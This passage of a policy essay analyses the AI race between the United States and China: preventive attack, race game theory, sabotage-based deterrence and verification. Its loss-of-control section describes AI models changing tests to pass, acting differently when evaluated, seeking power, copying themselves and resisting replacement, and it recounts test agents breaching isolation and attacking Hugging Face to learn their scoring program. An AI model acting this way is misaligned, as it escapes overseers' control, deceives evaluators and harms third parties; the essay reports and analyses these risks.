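*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such a war more or less likely. It gives several reasons to think an attack on a rival's AI programme is unlikely. The first is that the benefits are uncertain, because a government would be going to war over a machine that doesn't exist yet and might disappoint. Suppose leaders in the sea route example see only a 20% chance that the rival's AI will work as feared, and otherwise expect to keep their 60% chance of winning. Peace is then worth up to 5.5 on average, and they would prefer war only if it cost less than 0.5, even without nuclear weapons.

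The attack might also fail to stop the rival. Bombs can wreck a data centre, but the rival's researchers would still know how to train the model, and copies of it might exist elsewhere. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger and more secret programme. If an attack delayed the rival by only a year, the attacker would then face the same problem with a more hostile rival.

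Attacking a rival's data centres would be most dangerous if the rival had nuclear weapons. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country has nuclear weapons. The risk of a wider war may also protect a country without them. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

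Finally, leaders have to believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI policy, reported "a lot of skepticism" inside the administration about an intelligence explosion.

Disbelief may be the least durable of these protections. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast of an intelligence explosion back to 2027 within weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. A government with access to secret results could change its mind just as quickly. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become helps them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

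Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats of preventive attack on AI programmes are credible. If he is right, a country that is ahead will probably ignore them. But if a threat turned out to be serious, ignoring it could lead to a war that neither side wanted.

A deliberate attack by one nuclear power on another's AI programme looks unlikely as long as both have secure nuclear forces and doubt that superintelligence is near. If both conditions changed within a few months, past restraint would be weak evidence of what leaders would do.

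### What rivals can't see

Satellites can count missile silos and show a data centre's size and power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this secrecy and the possibly irreversible benefits of acting first together create an incentive for a "digital first strike". Even with full access to a model, inspectors would struggle to judge how much military power it adds, because today's AI tests are imprecise.

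Poor information can cause a war without any shift in power. Suppose both states in the earlier example have powerful AI, and neither can judge the other's. One thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. With a prize worth 10, they expect 7 and 6 from fighting, minus the costs of war. If war costs each of them less than 1.5, no division of the prize can satisfy both. AI could make such mutual optimism more common. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its networks.

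In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period before AGI in which nobody knows who has which capabilities. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer, because states would reach a shared understanding of the risks earlier. Miles Brundage argues in the same book that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

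Kreps may be right that ambiguity is dangerous, but her remedy requires competitors to reveal what they can do, and a race gives them reasons to hide it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, explain that outsiders could not easily discover these capabilities themselves because civilian and military AI are often the same product, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and commercial secrets.

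Taiwan adds a more familiar source of conflict. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. As long as both China and the United States can buy those chips, a war that closed the factories would hurt both countries. If export controls cut China off completely, closing the factories would mainly hurt the United States and its allies. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence might then see a blockade as a way to delay it. Actual controls have been less strict, and the United States has loosened them several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

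TIME describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising, in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The game shows how one step could lead to another, but it is not independent evidence that this would happen, because the rules reflect its designers' belief that powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous.

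### When racing is the rational choice

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, they play once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual sabotage is an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

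Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes competition worse. The prospects improve when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could make it rational for the countries to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

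A separate RAND model shows with explicit payoffs why shared risk can have this effect. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two identical countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives the smaller amount B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay c, the cost of a shared catastrophic risk. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

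(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival stays careful. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows what one country can expect with these invented values.

| Country's choice | Low risk (c = 1), rival careful | Low risk, rival accelerates | High risk (c = 2), rival careful | High risk, rival accelerates |
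|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 4.8 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Accelerate | 7.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 5 |

When the risk is low, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 6 instead of the 7 they would get if both were careful. When the risk is high, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Mutual restraint then becomes a second equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration, so cooperation is possible but not assured.

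The higher the shared risk, the less trust cooperation requires. With c = 2, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful too. With c = 6, the threshold falls to 20%. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, which would let each government check what the other was doing.

They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any of them. If AGI is probably still many rounds away, the threat of permanent racing can keep both countries careful, provided that developing steadily leaves them better off in the meantime than if both raced. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. If so, governments would find it easiest to agree on restraint while superintelligence still seemed distant, when they would feel the least need for it.

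These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries agree about the payoffs, and that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer added more than 1.2 to the shared cost in the example, a country would do better to stay careful even when its rival accelerated, so racing by both would no longer be an equilibrium. The model also treats the follower's share as a single number, although earlier sections showed how much it depends on copying and diffusion.

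*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse potential catastrophe enlarges the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational actors deploy AGI even though they expect a loss after allowing for risk. Each expects to suffer the catastrophe even if its rival causes it, so holding back alone would give up the prize without removing the danger. Both papers imply that actors who fear a shared disaster still need a way to act together.

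The game that best describes a race may also change between building a weapon and using it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical nuclear weapon that costs 1 to build and lets a sole owner take 2 from the other side. Both sides build it and lose 1 each, although neither would lose anything if both refrained. Using such weapons against a state that can retaliate is a different game, because the attacker suffers too. Superintelligence would resemble the first game if it gave a lasting monopoly on power, and might resemble the second if nuclear deterrence survived.

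### How people could lose control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and no one can stop or correct them. It could begin with ordinary training. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, which only approximate what they want. For example, a model rewarded when its software passes a set of tests may learn to change the tests. Developers can correct this if they notice it, but they may not notice a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Advanced models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and some behave differently as a result.

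A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal might seek all of these. Rendall and colleagues note that it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. They accept that none of this is certain, and quote Rose Hadshar, who wrote in a 2023 review that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey the same year, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

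The commitment problem could then arise between people and machines. An AI that expects its developers to replace it has a reason to resist first, and developers who fear this have a reason to shut it down early. As the AI became more capable, its assurances would become less credible, much like a rising state's.

### How competition can weaken safety work

Suppose a laboratory needs three months to test a new model thoroughly, and its closest rival is two months behind. The laboratory loses its lead if it finishes the tests, but if it stops after a month to stay ahead, it may miss a serious fault. A race between states could create the same pressure across a whole country, and secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to find the faults.

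Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this choice in a 2016 model in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins and each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. More teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger. Better information about who is ahead can also raise it, because teams that know they are level have more reason to skip precautions. The openness that Kreps hopes would calm a race might therefore make a careless release more likely, even if it made a surprise attack less likely.

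Disagreement about what is safe adds to the risk. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at AGI, though only a few companies can build frontier models today.

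Governments might also knowingly accept a high risk of losing control of AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials could tolerate a risk above 10% if the alternative were falling behind.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

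METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 unauthorised messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

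Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. It is strong evidence that isolation can fail and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not authorise. It also shows that detection can be slow, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents. A more capable system might use that time to hide copies of itself.

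OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, and they appear to have gone far beyond the permitted limits to better understand how it was scored. The incident does not prove that they wanted power for its own sake or would have fought an attempt to shut them down. They were not superintelligent, and OpenAI was able to act against them once it understood what had happened.

The incident also does not show that competition was to blame, because a laboratory with no rivals could have set up the same faulty test. To support the argument about racing, investigators would need evidence that OpenAI skipped a precaution because it feared falling behind. OpenAI's later conduct is partial evidence against that argument. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training, so a company in a close commercial race did slow down after a visible failure. A failure that nobody noticed would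 not create the same pressure to slow down.

### The Manhattan Trap and the triple risk

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions often behind calls for a race also make the race more dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader also has a strong reason to hurry, which makes it more likely to lose control of the system. Even if the leader avoids both war and loss of control, whoever directs the AI may be powerful enough to overthrow democracy at home.

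This argument is a good reply to anyone who counts superintelligence as decisive when listing its benefits but expects rivals to treat it as an ordinary technology. A state could still have reasons to compete. It might expect a useful but limited lead, which would give its rival less reason for war. Or it might believe the lead would be decisive while its rival does not, and hope to finish before the rival changes its mind. That plan could work only if the rival remained sceptical while the evidence for superintelligence grew.

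Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of being overtaken, war and loss of control. At most one side can win the race, and it may not be the country that started it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has a 60% chance of finishing first, and the race carries a 10% risk of war and a 15% risk of losing control. If these risks are independent, the country has about a 46% chance of winning without either disaster. A government that considered only its chance of finishing first would overestimate its prospects.

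A race makes sense only if several other assumptions hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave no decisive advantage. Racing would also not be urgent if nobody else were racing. Those who defend racing on moral grounds must also show that one side's victory would be much better for the world, not only for the winner.

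Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could create one, because China may feel forced to join. China could have a secret programme that shows no public signs, but fear of such a programme can also start a security dilemma, even if neither side has hostile intent.

### Whether a careful leader would be safer

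Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the risk of losing control. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and use part of the lead for safety work. A country 12 months ahead could test its AI for six months and still finish first, while a country level with its rival would have no time to spare. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives this some support, since a team with a large lead in skill can take more precautions without losing the race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between AI safety and vigorous efforts to win.

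The argument works best for a lead that already exists. A country racing to create one has to hurry, which the lead is supposed to make unnecessary, and it may not get far enough ahead to slow down. The lead may also be smaller than it looks. If Chinese models are seven months behind the best American ones but another American company is only one month behind, the leading laboratory has one month to spare unless the government can make its domestic competitors wait too.

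The leader must also choose to use the time well. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, given its limited concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to accept American terms, or become unable to refuse them, without first starting a war.

A secure lead could therefore make loss of control less likely but war more likely. While American engineers use the 12 months for testing, Chinese leaders could come to fear that they will soon be powerless. Even a careful United States would need to convince them that it would not use its advantage to overthrow their government, and the commitment problem makes that promise especially hard to believe.

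## Strategies proposed for keeping the gains and limiting the risks

Mitre's warning that progress on one security problem may worsen another also applies to whole strategies. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he writes that a new Manhattan Project makes sense for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but it might spur China to race. He adds that a moratorium until developers were sure they could control AI would reduce the risk of losing control, but a country that ignored it could get ahead and weaponize the technology.

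### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first and use their lead to set the rules. He assumes that superintelligence is decisive even against nuclear powers, and that a lead of a few months or years may be enough. He also assumes that democracies would use it better. A dictator with robot police and soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising, so his rule might never end. He thinks democracies are better at correcting their mistakes, though he doesn't claim to know the right values.

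His plan starts with security, because he thinks a lead is worthless if China can steal the algorithms or the finished model. The United States would also build the largest data centres at home, and the laboratories would work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He hopes for a lead of about two years, part of which developers could spend on safety. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on dangerous AI. He models this offer on the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with nuclear power.

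The plan fails if China keeps up, and Aschenbrenner explains how it could. In the ten years to 2024, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States' total. Less efficient chip factories might not hold it back much either. He estimated that manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and that chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. Even if manufacturing cost China three times as much, a data centre would cost at most about 24% more. These estimates cover only cost and don't show that China could make enough chips.

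The main objection to primacy is that states tend to arm and ally against a power that threatens to dominate them, which political scientists call counterbalancing. An open American bid for hegemony could push China into a faster and less careful AI programme and bring it closer to Russia. Military superiority also doesn't guarantee obedience. The United States has an economy more than 1,000 times the size of Afghanistan's, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. That was a limited war fought with limited commitment, and enforcing AI rules around the world might be similar.

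Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government project in the American desert would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to attack, and that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. They don't expect China to wait quietly until the United States can dictate terms.

Aschenbrenner replies that the obvious alternative, a treaty, would be even less stable. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by secretly breaking a treaty. This is a serious problem for treaties, but China might still attack before the United States could offer the deal. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike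 to be "tremendous".

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published an alternative in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The best known of its three parts is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state would sabotage any rival's attempt to monopolise superintelligence. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying.

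MAIM assumes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, and that AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues say these conditions already hold, so they present MAIM as both a description of the world and a policy for making it safer.

They propose that states agree on an escalation ladder, so that each side knows what to expect and doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war:

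1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages through a flaw in Slack or the iPhone.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the model turns out worse than planned.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

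Hendrycks and colleagues hope that cyberattacks will make physical attacks unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may not notice covert sabotage. This lowers the risk of retaliation but also weakens deterrence, since a developer that blames its own software for a failed run learns nothing about the rival's resolve.

To keep MAIM stable, states would have to leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They want governments to agree to build large data centres far from cities and not to fortify them. Building one underground would in any case take three to five times as long. States would also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules, and might eventually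 install jointly controlled off-switches. The standoff is meant to give states time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

The second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers would guard their model weights and block dangerous requests. States would also agree not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists, because nobody can take back a file once it is public.

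But Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend making laboratories secure against rival superpowers, which is the first step in Aschenbrenner's plan. They think this would take years, drive away foreign researchers, and make MAIM less stable, because rivals that couldn't see into a laboratory might assume the worst.

The third part, competitiveness, would let states compete in less dangerous ways. The United States would make more of its own chips and drones, admit more foreign AI scientists, and write laws for AI agents. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) also predicts that national power will depend on applying AI to thousands of ordinary tasks.

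### Would rivals know when to attack?

MAIM could fail if a state misses a real bid for superintelligence or attacks a harmless project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which China buys huge numbers of chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

False alarms could be common even with good spying. Suppose one in 50 large AI projects is a real attempt to build superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of the real ones but also raise the alarm over 5% of the others. Of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. A government frightened into acting on these alarms would usually attack the wrong target, so a cautious one would rarely attack.

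Spies may also watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had achieved so much with so few resources. An intelligence explosion could also move faster than spies can report it. Spying may itself speed up the race, since an agent who can see how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough may also be able to steal it.

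Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that needs no people. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, and nobody has established whether a rival should become alarmed at 50%, 90% or 99%. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly argues that deterrence needs clearer red lines. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence.

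*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) offers the most detailed criticism of the threat itself. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough might also be able to block any attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. If both sides did take the threat seriously, they would watch each other so nervously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since repeated the paper's main points.

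Dispersed computing would make sabotage less effective as well as less credible. If each successful attack set a project back by three months, the attacker would need four successes a year just to keep it from advancing. This would become harder as the developer used more sites and kept more copies.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

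Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these objections, arguing that a saboteur doesn't need to hit every data centre if it can threaten something else the rival values, and that inspections could replace much of the spying. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". On this view, states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should agree on some limits.

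That is plausible for the lower rungs of the ladder, since states already spy on and hack one another, but much less convincing for the upper rungs. A threat to attack targets unrelated to AI is a threat of war, and it is credible only if the state making it would rather fight than fall behind.

### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers have proposed several strategies that don't depend on stopping a rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whichever route the technology takes. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the transition to taking a boat through unmapped rapids, where staying upright matters more than overtaking the other boats.

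They assume that governments have little control over the pace of AI and can't see far ahead. They also expect AI to advance at different speeds in different fields, so the transition may last longer than many people imagine. Their model is the change in nuclear strategy between the 1950s and the late 1960s. At first, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. Once both had forces that could survive an attack, leaders had more time to think in a crisis and could make some mistakes without disaster.

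To achieve something similar with AI, the United States would make its data centres, power supplies and laboratories harder to disable, so that a rival would gain less by attacking them. Suppose an attack today could halt American AI development for two years, but backup power and spare sites would cut the delay to two months. A rival that needed at least a year to catch up would no longer have much reason to attack. The United States would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, so that an enemy with a temporary lead would not be tempted to attack.

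In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that this kind of resilience is also a competitive advantage, because a country that can absorb accidents and attacks can keep using AI while others stop to recover.

The strategy would fail if a rival gained an advantage too suddenly for anyone to adapt, or if the United States lost control of its own AI. Stronger power supplies don't make an AI system easier to control, and a data centre that is hard for an enemy to disable might also be harder for its owner to shut down. Frelinger and Mueller would answer that their concern is war, and that avoiding it leaves more time for other problems. That is reasonable as long as other policies deal with loss of control, but their strategy doesn't provide those policies or limit the pace of AI development.

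### Resilience and mutual restraint

Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, rests on a more definite forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. Biology and strategic decisions, for example, may be too complex and unpredictable for extra intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If he is right, no single breakthrough will let one state dominate the rest, and the greater danger is a series of smaller disasters, such as an attack on a power grid or an engineered disease.

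Under this strategy, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this preparation the most important part of the strategy. It includes better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and training people to keep essential services running when computers fail.

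A sudden jump in capability would undermine this plan, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes such a jump somewhat easier to imagine. Leaders could also mistakenly believe that a jump was near. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, but he wrote this before METR published its findings.

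He replies that resilience would still reduce the shock. A state that knows it could survive an attack and strike back has less reason to panic about a rival's progress. This depends on the state still being able to retaliate once superintelligence exists, which is more likely with a large and varied nuclear arsenal than with a small one.

Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout both conflict with MAIM because they recommend dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, and MAIM works only if that infrastructure stays vulnerable. If a government hardened its data centres for defensive reasons, a rival that believed in MAIM would see it as preparing a bid for monopoly.

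### Keeping options open

In September 2026, RAND published a strategy called Freedom of Action, which makes no forecast. *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026) explains that every established strategy relies on unconfirmed assumptions, and that committing too early or too late would close off other options.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND compares seven basic strategies. Three are meant to make it possible to live with advanced AI. The United States could dominate its development, build it jointly with China and others, or prepare society for it through voluntary commitments, testing and incident reporting. Three others are based on the view that advanced AI is too dangerous to allow. One is a global moratorium. In another, the United States would stop its own most advanced work and prevent anyone else's, by force if necessary. The third, a last resort, is to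 build self-sufficient settlements that could survive hostile AI. The seventh strategy is acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid improvement to produce safe AI.

RAND names five uncertainties that should decide between them:

- How close dangerous AI is.
- Whether people can live safely alongside it.
- Whether states can agree to hold back.
- Whether one state could gain a decisive advantage.
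- Whether governments could suppress AI programmes at home and abroad.

A moratorium makes the most sense if danger is close and agreement is possible. If agreement is impossible despite the danger, only harsher methods are left.

Until the answers are clearer, RAND wants the United States to fund capabilities that several strategies would need. These include better knowledge of what foreign and domestic AI can do, technology for verifying agreements, plans for emergencies, and security agencies that can use AI well. These take years to build. For example, if a verification system takes three years to develop and the government starts only when it sees clear evidence of danger, it can't offer a verified treaty until three years later. Having two years of the work already done would cut that wait to one year.

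A government could use keeping its options open as an excuse for never choosing. Some options also expire while it waits. For example, an agreement to cap training runs is easier to reach before a rival has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in larger ones. Under this strategy, the government therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would trigger which response.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. His company would benefit from some of the spending RAND recommends, but his comparison points to the main cost of Freedom of Action, which is paying for precautions that may prove unnecessary.

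### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Most of these strategies would be safer if a leading state could convince others that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They assume that rivals may fear an American advantage enough to start a preventive war, even if the advantage never materialises.

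They give two reasons why ordinary promises wouldn't be enough. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is the commitment problem that any rising state faces. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may change his mind once dominance is within reach.

States usually make promises believable through costly signals, which are actions that a dishonest state would find too expensive. Patell and Guest find that some of these signals would not work here. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by overthrowing its rivals. If it spends 10 now to appear peaceful, it ends up with 90 if it attacks later and −10 if it doesn't. Attacking is still better by 100, so spending the 10 doesn't show that the leader is peaceful.

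A penalty that depends on later behaviour works better. The leader could place assets worth 120 in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the leader kept its promise. If the leader stood to gain 100 from attacking, it would then suffer a net loss of 20. But if economic growth raised that gain to 1,000, the same deposit would no longer deter it. The third party would also have to be able to keep the assets from a state that might by then be stronger than everyone else combined.

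Damage to its reputation is another penalty that a country would face only if it broke its promise. This may be too small to deter the United States, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant United States might care little about foreign opinion.

The strongest option is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it impossible for the United States to use its AI to overthrow a rival. For example, developers might train models to refuse requests that would violate another country's sovereignty. At present, users can often get around such refusals, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply train them away. The guarantee would also have to cover every later model, so an AI asked to help design its successor would have to refuse unless the successor had the same restriction. Nobody knows how to ensure this, and a method for making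 an AI's behaviour permanent could also lock in bad rules.

Patell and Guest don't think the United States could easily reassure a rival that was certain of what would happen, but real rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then try to overthrow them. Multiplied together, these give a 12% risk of an attempted overthrow. If imperfect signals cut that 40% to 20%, the risk falls to 6%. That could be enough to prevent a war that China would start only at a risk of 10% or more.

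Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. Regular diplomacy could show whether China believed American assurances. The documents that tell developers how a model should behave could include respect for sovereignty, and rules within the government could make that provision hard to remove. Critics may object that reassuring an adversary is a concession. Patell and Guest reply that it would mainly serve the United States, because a war with China would be extremely damaging even if America won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

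### Slowing down or stopping

Some researchers and companies want to slow or stop the development of superintelligence. They assume that developers don't yet know how to control such a system, and that the benefits can be delayed until they do. A joint slowdown also requires the main competitors to prefer slowing down together over racing.

The strongest version comes from MIRI, a Californian research organisation. In May 2025 its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher published a research agenda called *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They favour an international "Off Switch", followed by a halt. Countries would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and then use them to stop developing the most advanced systems. Building the Off Switch first would help even governments that are undecided about a halt, because they could then stop quickly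 if evidence of danger grew.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is much milder. It calls for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. METR's assessment of Anthropic, despite its redactions, suggests how useful such evaluators could be. They can inform a decision to slow down, but someone else has to make it and get competitors to follow.

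A slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 5% a year, and a pause postpones this by two years. After the pause, income would stay about 5.6% lower than it would have been without one for as long as the faster growth lasted, because (1.02/1.05)² is about 0.944. If AI would have raised growth to 20%, income would be about 28% lower. New medicines would also arrive later, so some people they might have saved would die.

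Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces risk. Cutting the chance of losing control from 15% to 10% would almost exactly offset a 5.6% loss of income, since 0.90 × 0.944 is about 0.85, the chance of avoiding disaster without a pause. At 20% growth, even removing the whole 15% risk wouldn't make up for the lost income in those years. But the comparison is biased towards going ahead because it treats the two losses as equally lasting, when an economy can catch up after a pause and losing control of a superintelligence might be permanent. A pause would still cost money and gain little if developers didn't use it to make AI safer.

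The main objection to a voluntary moratorium is that somebody will cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues call it implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. Without verification, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue too.

Supporters can reply that states sometimes cooperate against shared dangers, as Root's model of the race allows. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could manage the misuse of AGI alone, and describes their 2024 agreement to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands as a modest basis for further talks. But a shared goal isn't enough unless each side can check what the other is doing.

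### Verification through chips and data centres

Algorithms are easy to hide, so most verification proposals focus on chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an anti-smuggling system that could also help verify a treaty. Each chip would have a licence, and its owner would report every sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there.

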